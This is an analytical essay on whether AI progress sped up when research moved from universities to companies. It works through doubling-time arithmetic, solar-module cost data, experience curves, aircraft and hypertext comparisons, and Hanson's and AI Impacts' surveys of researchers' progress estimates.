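# Measuring the pace of AI progress before and after research moved from universities to companies

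## What it means to measure the pace of AI, and when companies took the lead

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which artificial intelligence systems get better at the tasks people set them. Researchers, investors and governments can't measure it directly, so they estimate it from evidence such as computing power, test scores, published papers, sales and expert opinion. For much of the field's history, universities and publicly funded research produced most of the leading systems (the academic phase). Companies now build, fund and sell most of them (the industrial phase). It is hard to say whether this shift also changed the pace, largely because the two phases left different kinds of evidence.

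In August 2016, the futurist J. Storrs Hall argued in *The coming AI phase change* that AI was probably about to speed up because it was moving from academia into industry. He had worked in both, and in his experience academia put more weight on looking clever and industry more on getting results. He also expected that once AI visibly worked, money and talent would pour in and speed up results, which would attract more money, as had happened with aircraft. Hall forecast exponential growth but conceded, "I still don't know how to label the Y-axis."

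Peter McCluskey, who blogs on AI forecasts, took Hall's hypothesis seriously and tried to test it on other industries that might have gone through a similar change, but was deterred by how hard it was to estimate an industry's progress while academia drove it. He thought something important had quite likely happened in AI about a decade earlier, including an acceleration in its effects on people. He found it less clear that AI was approaching human intelligence any faster.

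### Figures of merit and indicators

Hall lacked a figure of merit, a single quantity that measures how good a technology is. Solar panels have dollars per watt, and speech recognition has word error rate, the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. AI as a whole has nothing comparable. Hall considered IQ but dropped it because psychologists devised it to track human intellectual development, and by the time it made sense to give a machine an IQ, human-level AI would be more or less built.

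People measure the pace of AI indirectly, using three kinds of indicators. Input indicators measure what goes into research, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. Output indicators measure what the resulting systems can do, such as how accurately a program labels photographs on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Outcome indicators measure what happens when people use the systems, such as how many people open a chatbot in a given month.

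The three can change at different rates. Hall quotes the economist Robin Hanson's objection that doubling the number of researchers in an area will probably double the number of papers, which is very different from doubling useful progress. A model can also gain millions of users without being improved, because its price falls or a phone maker builds it in. McCluskey, in his answer to Hall, likewise saw signs of acceleration in outcomes but was unsure about outputs.

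### Doubling times, and two meanings of acceleration

Many AI indicators grow by a roughly constant percentage, and for these the doubling time is a convenient summary. If a quantity grows from x1 to x2 over a period Δt, its doubling time is

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(x2/x1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio ln(x2/x1)/ln 2 is the number of doublings that fit into the observed growth, and the formula divides the period by that number.

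Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,000 models, reports in *Data on AI Models* that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. With Δt at 12 months and the ratio at 4.4, the doubling time T is 12 × 0.693 / 1.482, or about 5.6 months, which the institute rounds to six. The formula is also useful for checking published figures against each other. Epoch AI reports on the same page that the cost of training the largest models grows 2.4 times a year and doubles every eight months, but growth of 2.4 times a year implies a doubling time of nine and a half months.

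The accuracy of a doubling time depends on the accuracy of the first and last compute figures used to calculate it. Epoch AI grades its estimates by reliability, and even those in the best grade may be off by a factor of three in either direction. If compute grows 4.4 times a year and the later figure is off by that much, the calculated doubling time could range from 5.2 to 6.1 months over ten years of growth, but from 3 to 22 months over a single year. Showing that the pace changed in a particular year therefore requires either very accurate data or many years of data before and after the change.

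Steady doubling also looks different on linear and logarithmic scales. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a linear scale, where equal distances mean equal amounts, the first five years fill about 3% of the chart's height and look flat, while the tenth year alone fills half of it. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal ratios, every year adds the same step and the line is straight. Hall mentions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil liked to cite the Human Genome Project as an example of dramatic acceleration. A project that is 1% complete will finish within seven years if it doubles its total every year, with no change in its doubling time.

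"Acceleration" can mean that each year's step is bigger than the last, which is true of any steady exponential growth, or that the doubling time is getting shorter, which bends the line on a logarithmic chart upwards. Hall predicted a phase change into a higher growth mode, which would show up as such a bend. A steep curve on a linear chart is not evidence for it, because steady exponential growth produces one too.

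Even whether a trend bends depends on what the axis measures. If a system's usefulness rises with the logarithm of its training compute, then doubling compute every six months adds the same amount of usefulness each year. If usefulness rises in proportion to compute, it also doubles every six months. This problem hardly comes up with solar panels, because buyers care directly about the price in dollars. It comes up for nearly every indicator of AI progress, so Hall's unlabelled axis was a substantive problem as well as a gap in his presentation.

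### When companies took the lead

The usual way to date the shift is to count the "notable" models in Epoch AI's database. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence publishes the counts each year in its AI Index. The 2023 edition of the *AI Index Report* dated the shift to 2014. Until then academia released most of the significant machine learning models, but in 2022 companies released 32 and academia released three. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* counted 51 models from industry in 2023, 15 from academia and 21 from the two together. *The 2025 AI Index Report* found that industry's share rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024. For 2025, the *AI Index Report 2026* counted 87 models from industry, five joint ones, two from other bodies and one from academia.

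These counts deserve some suspicion. Epoch AI treats a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than a million dollars to develop. These criteria mix inputs, outputs and outcomes, and the ones for users and cost favour companies almost by definition, since few universities have a million users or can spend a million dollars on one model.

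Affiliation is also hard to classify. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry. The AI Index has used a stricter rule, under which a model with any partner other than another company does not count as industry's. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, reprints that rule in a note, which adds that academic work can take years to win recognition. Recent academic counts therefore run low, and the 2025 count of one academic model may rise. Stanford HAI does revise its totals. The three categories in its 2024 edition add up to 87 models for 2023, whereas the 2026 edition charts 119 for that year, though some of the difference may be models from governments and non-profits.

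Still, a different method shows a change in the same direction. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the 25% of models that used the most compute for their time, from a set of 650 chosen without regard to number of users or cost. Academic labs built around 65% of these high-compute models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have dominated since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022.

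Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found the same tilt toward industry in a 2023 article in *Science*, which Eastwood summarised in *Study* for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Industry's share of the ten largest models, by number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, industry, alone or with university partners, has held the best result 91% of the time since 2020, up from 62% before 2017. If joint teams are counted as industry, companies often led on benchmarks well before they dominated the largest models.

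Other criteria give other answers:

- **Papers.** Here the lead has not changed hands. Academia wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, by Stanford HAI's count. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers of the year even fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable models rose. Companies may simply be publishing less of what they know: developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.
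- **Talent.** About 20% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry two decades before the *Science* article and roughly 70% at the time of it, Eastwood reports. The share in the United States and Canada peaked at 77% in 2022, according to the blog post *AI in Academia*, and stood at 62.75% in 2024 in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Since the number of graduates rose by 22% in those two years, companies hired about as many as before and universities absorbed the growth.
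- **Spending.** Industry was far ahead by the time comparable figures appear. US civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about what Google's parent company had spent on its subsidiary DeepMind alone in 2019. Ahmed and his co-authors put industry's worldwide spending in 2021 at more than $340 billion. Public money has not obviously caught up: Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) gives $831 million for US public spending on AI-related contracts in 2023, a narrower category.

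The date when companies took the lead therefore depends on the measure. It was around 2014 or 2015 for notable models and around 2017 for the models that used the most compute, and companies have not taken the lead in papers. This complicates any test of Hall's idea, because a before-and-after comparison needs a date to divide the data. A bigger problem is that technique, hardware and ownership all changed within a few years. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off around 2012, and training compute began doubling roughly every six months at about the same time. Hall would have counted better hardware as part of his mechanism, since he blamed slow progress partly on underfunded academics working on machines that were too small. Even so, a change in the pace of progress around 2015 would not by itself be enough to identify which of the three had caused it.

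### Why the academic phase is hard to measure

Academic and industry researchers also have different aims, and which group comes out ahead depends on the measure. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares conference papers published between 1995 and 2020. Papers from 2015 by industry-only teams were 74% more likely than those by academic-only teams to be among the most-cited 10% five years later. They also scored 42% higher on an index of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper but not the work it built on. Academic teams scored higher on novelty. In 2020, their median score for atypicality, which measures how unusual a paper's combination of references is, was 2.8 times that of industry teams. Of the highly cited models from 2022 that set a new best result, 25 came from industry and two from academia.

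At first sight this supports Hall, since academics pursue new ideas and companies produce what others use. But Liang and colleagues caution that citation measures may not capture real technological advance. Besiroglu and colleagues note that industry is interested in small improvements to problems researchers have already explored at length, where academics expect fewer new insights. Benchmarks register these small improvements, while an unusual idea that pays off ten years later doesn't show up in any measure at the time. If the field moved from pursuing unusual ideas to making small improvements, measured progress would speed up even if the underlying pace stayed the same.

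The incentives affected record-keeping too. Houssard (2025) argues in *Towards Industrial Convergence* that academics build their standing on publications and treat code mainly as a means to them, whereas in industry working code brings both credit and revenue. A university group that has published a result has little reason to maintain the program and run it on the same test every year, as a long series of measurements would require. Hall encountered the attitude behind this in 2005, when five vehicles had just finished a driverless-car race and a fellow AI researcher dismissed the achievement, saying the winners had only recombined known techniques. The field had advanced greatly in 18 months if judged by miles driven but had barely moved if judged by novelty, and there was no agreed measure of progress to decide between the two views.

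University labs also rarely sold their systems, so there are no prices or sales figures for measuring what an improvement was worth to buyers or how many people wanted it.

Hindsight shapes the remaining evidence. Stanford HAI counts AI papers back to 2013 using a current classifier whose topics include large language models, so today's view of the field partly determines which older papers count as AI. Lists of important models have a similar bias. The 173 models that Liang and colleagues examined span seven decades, but almost 80% date from the last of those decades. Each needed at least 1,000 citations to qualify, which is a much harder test for a model from 1975, when far fewer people were writing papers that could cite it. A chart of such models by year would rise steeply even if good ideas had arrived at a constant rate.

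## Aircraft, solar panels and hypertext before and after companies took over

Hall predicted that AI would speed up as companies took over the research. That pattern should be easier to check in technologies where the shift happened long ago. Solar panels have the best data, with prices in dollars per watt going back to the 1950s. Aircraft and hypertext (text with links from one document to another) have less data, but they show problems that are hard to see from solar panels alone.

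### The cost and efficiency of solar panels

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, reconstructed the cost of making a typical silicon solar module (panel) in 1980, 2001 and 2012. They also collected the physical quantities that affect this cost, including efficiency (the share of the sunlight's energy that a module turns into electricity) and the thickness of the wafers (the slices of silicon that manufacturers turn into cells).

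| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Yearly change, 1980–2001 | Yearly change, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost (2015 dollars per watt) | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 | −8.9% | −11.4% |
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | +2.3% | +1.4% |
| Wafer thickness (micrometres) | 500 | 300 | 180 | −2.4% | −4.5% |
| Typical plant size (megawatts a year) | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 | +13% | +48% |

The yearly changes are compound rates. For cost, (4.08/29.07)^(1/21) is 0.911, a fall of 8.9% a year, and (1.08/4.08)^(1/11) is 0.886, a fall of 11.4% a year. Costs halved every 7.4 years before 2001 and every 5.7 years afterwards, which is the kind of change Hall predicted. Efficiency gains slowed over the same years, so whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed down depends on which measure is used.

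Efficiency and cost are both valid measures. Efficiency is closer to what a physicist would call progress, but it can't pass 100%, so its percentage growth has to slow eventually, while cost can keep falling at the same rate for much longer. In percentage points, efficiency gains slowed only slightly, from 0.24 points a year to 0.20. Wafer thinning, another engineering measure, sped up. Wafers became 40% thinner in each period, and the later period was only about half as long.

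Kavlak and her co-authors used costs because prices include a mark-up that depends on competition. The average of the prices they list for comparison fell from about $30 to $4.43 in 2001 and $0.80 in 2012, a decline of 8.8% a year before 2001 and 14.4% a year afterwards. In 2012 the average price was below the average cost, which suggests that many manufacturers were selling at a loss. Shrinking margins therefore probably explain part of the faster fall in prices, and the same complication applies to falling AI prices.

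### What made the panels cheaper

To find out which changes mattered, the team wrote cost per watt as an equation. In simplified form it is

C = (S + M + P) / (W · y)

where S is the cost of the silicon in a module, M the cost of its other materials, P the costs that depend on factory size (such as labour and electricity), W the module's power and y the yield, the share of production that the factory doesn't have to discard. P is proportional to K^(−0.27), where K is the number of modules a factory makes in a year, so doubling a factory's output cuts these costs per module by 17%.

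Dividing up the credit is difficult because the variables changed together and their effects multiply. For each of the three parts of the cost per watt, the team took a representative value between its starting level C1 and its final level C2:

C̃ = (C2 − C1) / (ln C2 − ln C1)

They then multiplied this value by the logarithm of the factor by which a variable had changed that part. This choice of value makes the contributions add up exactly to the total. From 1980 to 2001, the representative values are $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant costs, or $12.33 together. Higher efficiency lowers all three, so its contribution is $12.33 × ln(13/8), or about $6, which is 24% of the $25 fall.

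The team then sorted the contributions by cause. It counted changes that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line as research and development, changes that came from repeated routine manufacturing as learning by doing, and savings from bigger plants or bulk buying as economies of scale. It attributed the gains from higher efficiency, larger wafers and using less silicon to research, and split the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. It counted cheaper silicon as a spillover from the semiconductor industry before 2001 and as an economy of scale afterwards.

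Under this sorting, research accounts for about 61% of the fall in cost before 2001 and 43% after it, while scale's share rises from 19% to 47%. The sorting depends partly on judgement. Assigning all the savings on other materials to research would raise its share after 2001 to 50%. Assigning them all to scale, and half of the wafer and silicon savings to learning by doing, would lower it to about 24%. In both cases, research would still account for more of the fall before 2001 than scale.

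Shares of the savings are also easy to misread because the total shrank. Bigger plants saved $2.07 per watt before 2001 and only $1.08 afterwards, even though their share of the savings more than quadrupled. Holding plant size fixed in the cost equation at its level at the start of each period shows their effect on the pace more clearly. Cost then falls 7.8% a year before 2001 and 7.5% a year afterwards, so in this model larger factories account for the entire speed-up.

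That supports Hall's point about money better than his point about incentives, which McCluskey took to be the more important of the two. Solar power attracted a lot of money and its factories became 75 times as large in 11 years, but there is little sign that research became more productive. The money also came by a different route from the one Hall had in mind. In MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, Gregory Nemet, a public affairs professor who was not part of the team, says government policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China drove the market's growth.

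The study can't show whether companies did better research than public laboratories, because its data don't separate the two. The team assumed that each produced half of the savings from research, roughly in line with what each spent. They then credited policies that stimulate the market with about 60% of the decline from 1980 to 2012, by adding scale (22%), learning by doing (7%) and half of research's 59%. The roughly 30% that MIT News reports for government-funded research is the other half of that 59%, so it comes from the assumed split and not from measuring what either sector achieved.

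### How solid the speed-up is

The comparison between the two periods uses only three cost figures, for 1980, 2001 and 2012, and all are uncertain. The 1980 figure is the midpoint of two estimates, $22.13 and $36, and the higher one is itself an average for modules that cost between $14 and $56. The 2001 figure is a single estimate. The 2012 figure averages five estimates between $0.78 and $1.34. With the high estimates for 1980 and 2012, cost fell 9.8% a year in the first period and 9.6% in the second, so the decline did not speed up. With the low estimates, it fell 7.7% a year and then 14.0%. Only one source, historical data from Paula Mints, covers all three years, and it gives annual declines of 7.7% and then 9.8%.

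The slowdown in efficiency is no more certain. Eight modules from a US government programme of about 1980 had efficiencies between 7.2% and 11.4%. If their average of 9.1% replaces the 8% in the table, efficiency grew 1.7% a year before 2001, not much faster than the 1.4% afterwards.

Even with perfect data, the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's price as a random walk with drift, which moves each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For solar modules, it estimates a trend of about −0.10 a year and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.15. If costs fluctuate as much as prices, the average yearly change over n years has a standard error of 0.15/√n, which is 0.033 for 21 years and 0.045 for 11. The standard error of the difference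 between the two periods is then √(0.033² + 0.045²), or 0.056, while the observed difference is 0.027 on the same logarithmic scale.

Shocks of ordinary size could therefore easily have produced the whole speed-up. To rule out chance at the usual 5% level, the two rates would have had to differ by about 11 percentage points a year. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction. For example, a silicon shortage from 2005 to 2008, between the study's dates, drove up the price of the industry's main raw material. McCluskey saw only weak signs of a phase change in solar prices around 2007, and the shortage and its end may explain some of them.

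The years before 1980 fit Hall's argument poorly. Farmer and Lafond give a price of $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. If a watt cost about $30 in 1980 in the same dollars, the price fell around 16% a year over those 24 years. That is faster than in either later period, even though solar power then had almost no mass market. Its first practical use was on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, and uses on the ground overtook uses in space only around 1980. Some of the fall came from a change of product, because satellites needed better and more reliable panels than roofs do.

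That period may not have been an academic one, however. McCluskey doubted that academia had ever dominated solar research enough for a shift to matter, and the evidence tends to support him. A company, Solarex, built the module that Kavlak and her co-authors took as typical of 1980, and built it for a US Department of Energy programme. National laboratories, universities and companies all helped make cells more efficient. In solar, the comparison is between a small industry that relied on public research and a large one that relied on subsidised demand, which is quite different from the change Hall described.

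### Experience curves

Many researchers plot costs against output instead of time. An experience curve relates the cost of a unit to cumulative production, the number of units anyone has ever made, and each doubling cuts the cost by a fixed share. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) traces its use in manufacturing to a 1936 study of aircraft production costs by Wright, an engineer and not one of the flying brothers. For solar modules the relationship is known as Swanson's law, and the usual estimate is about 20% per doubling. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put it at 23%. As a formula,

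c = c₁ · Q^(−w)

where c is the cost of a unit, Q is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost when Q is 1 and w is 0.38 for solar modules. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77.

On such a curve, costs fall faster when cumulative production doubles faster, even if no one gets better at cutting them. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, an industry that doubles its cumulative production every four years cuts its costs by 5.4% a year, and one that doubles it every two years cuts them by 10.6%. If companies take over and raise output, the line bends on a chart of costs against years, but the same data make a straight line when plotted against cumulative production with logarithmic scales on both axes. Hall worried about how to label his vertical axis, but the choice of horizontal axis also affects whether a chart shows a change of pace.

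It is hard to tell from data whether an experience curve or a plain time trend better describes falling costs. Lafond and colleagues tested both on 51 products by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the known costs. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true later production figures. The two are nearly interchangeable because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. For solar modules, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by about 0.32 a year. Multiplying that by the experience curve's exponent, 0.38, gives 0.12, almost exactly the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost.

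The direction of causation is also uncertain, because lower prices lead people to buy more. War production partly avoids this problem, since armies order what they need even when it is expensive. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that accumulated production and the passage of time contributed about equally to the falling cost of military goods in the Second World War.

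The curve needs production figures, which is a more basic problem for comparing an academic phase with an industrial one. A laboratory that has built one prototype doubles its cumulative production by building another, and a program that researchers share for free has no meaningful count of units. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate the production that came before each of their series by dividing the first recorded year's output by its growth rate. By this method, an industry that first reports 10 megawatts and grows 25% a year would already have made 40 megawatts. They concede that the method is largely untested.

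They left out technologies for which they had no production data. One was DNA sequencing, although its cost had fallen by about 57% a year, faster than that of any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. They also cite Funk and Magee (2015), who found that technologies can improve substantially before production experience builds up. An experience curve can't measure that early progress, which would make up most of an estimate of the pace under academia.

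### The technologies that leave a cost curve

The datasets behind these studies over-represent success. Most of the series come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers searched the literature and took what was available. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had gone up. This made sense because they wanted to forecast technologies that were improving, but the remaining 53 can't show how often technologies improve.

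Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a "strong sample bias" in their data and think the early rule of thumb of 20% per doubling almost surely came from a similar bias. Their estimates include 5% for wind turbines and 44% for transistors.

Comparing the same technology before and after companies took over cancels out a bias only if it raised the rate of improvement equally in both periods. But an academic idea that never finds a manufacturer usually leaves no cost curve, so the available cases are the ones that did well after companies adopted them. Companies also have the most reason to enter when a technology is about to work, so they may have come because they expected progress to speed up, rather than caused the speed-up themselves. The same may be true of AI, where companies took the lead shortly after deep learning had begun to succeed.

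### Aircraft

Hall's own example was aviation. In *The coming AI phase change*, he says that scientists ignored the Wright brothers' first flight for years and that almost no money went into aviation before 1910. The brothers' public demonstrations in Paris then set off a boom. By the end of the 1920s, Pan American was flying scheduled international services in eight-passenger Ford Tri-motors, and Hall says capabilities kept growing exponentially until the 1960s. He gives no figures for speed, range or payload over time to support this.

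Such a series would be easier to interpret than most measures of AI, because a mile is the same length in every decade. But before the Wrights, no powered aeroplane had made a sustained, controlled flight, so useful range and payload were zero. Nobody can calculate a growth rate from zero, so the earlier period has no rate to compare with the later one.

Engineers could have tracked another measure, such as lift, but Hall's history suggests that anyone who chose lift in 1900 would have missed the most important discovery. Many people could already build a machine that would get off the ground, but hardly anyone had recognised that the unsolved problem was balance and control.

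Another explanation for the boom doesn't depend on who employed the engineers. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* models a technology as a set of connected components and finds that a few of them can become bottlenecks, so that long periods without improvement alternate with large jumps. Control looks like such a bottleneck. Once the Wrights had removed it, aircraft could have improved quickly even if amateurs had stayed in charge, though surely not as quickly as they did with the industry's money.

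Companies did not take aviation over from academia either. The Wrights made bicycles, and Hall himself describes the field before their demonstrations as a hobby. Aviation shows how money can follow a visible success, but we can learn little from it about professors and their incentives.

### Hypertext

McCluskey used hypertext to separate how widely people use a technology from how good it is. Adoption took off in the early 1990s. Until then, only a big company that could pay for hardware and marketing could spread a hypertext system. Once many people had internet access, someone could do so by giving away a small amount of code. The software had barely become more powerful. Apple's HyperCard already let people link cards of text and pictures in the late 1980s, and the first web pages could do little more.

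A count of users, an outcome indicator, would have shown a dramatic phase change, while a list of the software's features, an output indicator, would have shown almost none. McCluskey treated this as weak evidence that AI could reach many more people without approaching human-level intelligence any faster.

The hypertext case is less clear-cut than it looks, because a link is more useful when there are more pages to link to. A reader in 1995 could reach far more text through the web than through HyperCard, and by that measure hypertext had improved enormously. McCluskey acknowledged such network effects but set them aside, which is reasonable when judging the software itself, although they were most of the improvement for a reader who wanted to find something.

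Hypertext also moved in the opposite direction from the one Hall described. Apple was selling its hypertext product before the web existed, and the web came from CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva, which gave the code away. Web adoption was already climbing when companies rushed in.

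## Robin Hanson's survey of how far AI had come

University AI research left no price series like the one for solar panels, but it did leave people who remembered what their field could do twenty years earlier. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, decided to ask them. In the summer of 2012 he attended a conference on probability in AI and tried to judge how far the field had come since the early 1990s. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that it had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he put the same question to people he met at conferences and workshops, most of whom had spent about twenty years in a subfield. He ended up with around 15 answers, and these are the ones that came with a figure or a clear verdict:

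| Asked in | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Probability (Hanson himself) | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | Not given |
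| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Early visual processing | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | No particular subfield | 5% | Not given |
| 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

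Hanson wanted people to judge their subfield as researchers saw it twenty years earlier. People looking back can define the field by the areas that did well, which makes progress look faster than it was. A researcher who started in 1992 hoping to make computers understand stories, and who now works on sorting emails, should give a figure for progress on understanding stories.

The last column matters most for judging whether companies changed the pace. All three people who saw no change answered in 2012. The four who saw acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them dated it to the previous few years, which means it began somewhere between 2011 and 2013. Deep learning took off at about that time, and companies began producing more notable models than universities a year or more later. If those three people were right, the acceleration began while universities still led. But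 they covered only three subfields, and two others reported a slowdown in 2014 and early 2015.

### From a percentage to a date

Hanson concluded that at current rates human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. The calculation behind this is short. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in n years and keeps up the same average speed, the time it still needs is

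n/f − n

At a rate of 5% in 20 years, the total is 20/0.05, or 400 years, with 380 still to go. That answer, given in 2012, implies a date of 2392. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) counts from 2020 instead and gets 372 years, which is also the median for Hanson's whole group. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, led by Katja Grace.

Small changes in the percentage greatly change the projected date. An answer of 10% in 2012 gives 2192, two centuries earlier than an answer of 5%, and few people could say with confidence which figure described their field better. The 20% for natural language processing gives 2093, while 0.5% means a wait of almost 4,000 years.

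Using the median also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It would arrive much sooner if a few fast-moving subfields were enough, and much later if every subfield had to reach that level.

### A larger survey with a shorter answer

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked in it. They then estimated what percentage of the way the area had come from where it was when they started to human-level ability at its tasks. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding those that put progress at 100% or more. Extrapolating from the reported progress gave a median of 36 years from 2020 to reach human-level ability, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

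Experience explains part of the gap. The median answer was 24 years for the 69 people with less than ten years in their area, 86 years for the 38 with at least ten, and 142 years for the eight with at least twenty. Eight answers are too few to estimate a median precisely. If those eight were a random sample of people with that much experience, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would have a 93% chance of containing the true median.

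The percentages need to differ surprisingly little to produce these medians. If everyone had answered 15%, the answer from someone with five years in the field would put human-level AI 28 years after 2016, or 24 years after 2020. Someone with 16 years in the field would put it 87 years after 2020, and someone with 25 years would put it 138 years after. Those are nearly the three medians AI Impacts found. These lengths of service are illustrative, but the match suggests that newcomers and veterans may have given similar percentages for very different stretches of time.

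AI Impacts mentions two possible explanations for this. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that newcomers had seen nearly as much of it as veterans, or newcomers may have overrated what they had seen. The first explanation has some support, because 67% of the respondents thought progress in their area was accelerating. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the same survey, gives slightly different figures: 65% saw faster progress in the second half of their career, 24% saw about equal progress and 11% saw faster progress in the first half. But for recent progress to explain the pattern alone, almost all the progress in a 25-year career would have to fall in its last five years. That is a much stronger claim than a faster second half, so I expect there was some overrating as well.

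Other differences between the surveys have the same effect. Hanson's group included knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which the machine learning researchers of 2016 did not cover. The later question also let respondents judge an area by the tasks it studies now, the bias Hanson had tried to avoid. Many named "deep learning" as their area, a label few people would have chosen in 1996. On the other hand, Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, wondered whether Hanson's conversational method led people to give modest answers, or answers that agreed with his own.

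### Why Hanson trusted the veterans

Grace was trying to explain why researchers who were asked directly for a date put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, while Hanson's percentages implied centuries. In 2016 this contradiction remained for the veterans but disappeared for the sample as a whole, because the median direct answer was also 36 years from 2020.

Hanson trusted the percentage estimates more than direct forecasts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that people asked about AI in general think abstractly and overlook messy details, whereas someone who has spent twenty years on a problem remembers every obstacle that remains. He also said that direct forecasts are inconsistent, since the median researcher in the 2016 survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 40 years, but expected the full automation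 of labour to take 100 years.

Hanson defended past experience as a guide only while the field keeps working with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. Hall predicted that a move into industry would change the people and the incentives. Hanson's extrapolation can't be used to test that prediction because it assumes no such change will happen.

### The computing power behind the 5%

Mark Xu, an AI researcher who drew on interviews with the forecaster Carl Shulman, objected that the twenty years before 2012 included a roughly thousandfold increase in the computing power available for AI, as well as twenty years of work. Assuming that progress will continue at the same rate for the next 372 years therefore means assuming that computing power will keep growing just as fast.

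They calculated that the largest training run in the 2390s would use about 10^76 operations. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every 7.7 years, so another 372 years at that rate would make it 10^48 times cheaper. World output had grown 3.5% a year, which would allow spending to rise by a factor of about 10^5 over the same period. Together, these would multiply the computing power of the largest run by 10^53, from the roughly 10^23 operations used to train the language model GPT-3.

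For comparison, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, takes 10^45 operations as a physical upper limit on the useful computation in all of evolution, which produced human intelligence without engineers. An estimate that requires 10^31 times as much is very hard to believe, and Xu and Shulman recognised that the trend would break physical limits long before reaching that amount.

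The objection is strong against an answer of 5% but weak against 10%, although the two answers are close. An answer of 10% in 2012 leaves 172 years from 2020, which by the same method leads to about 10^48 operations, only somewhat above Erdil's limit. The 2016 veterans' answers leave 142 years, which leads to 10^43, just below the limit, and the full sample's leave 36 years, which leads to 10^28.

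### Equal steps in dollars and in zeros

Xu and Shulman blamed the scale on which people judge progress, and illustrated this with savings. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. After 217 years it is $1 billion, a tenth of the goal. A saver who multiplied those 217 years by ten would expect the total wait to be about 2,170 years, although only 24 more are needed. On a logarithmic scale, a tenth of the way is $10, which the saver reaches after 24 years, and multiplying that by ten gives the right total.

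Hanson's respondents did not say which scale they had in mind, so an answer of 5% is compatible with very different dates for reaching human level. If 5% meant one-twentieth of human ability, and ability grew in proportion to computing power, a field needed to become 20 times better. With computing power growing a thousandfold every twenty years, that takes 20 × ln 20 / ln 1000, or just under nine years, so the typical subfield would have reached human level by 2021, which did not happen. If the scale was logarithmic, with each percentage point multiplying ability by the same factor, the wait is the original 380 years.

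Hanson can reply that the second reading is right, because progress may follow the logarithm of inputs. Each tenfold increase in computing power would then add the same few percentage points. Elsewhere he has come close to this view, measuring the remaining distance to human-level AI in doublings of the economy and saying that a faster-growing economy would reach it sooner.

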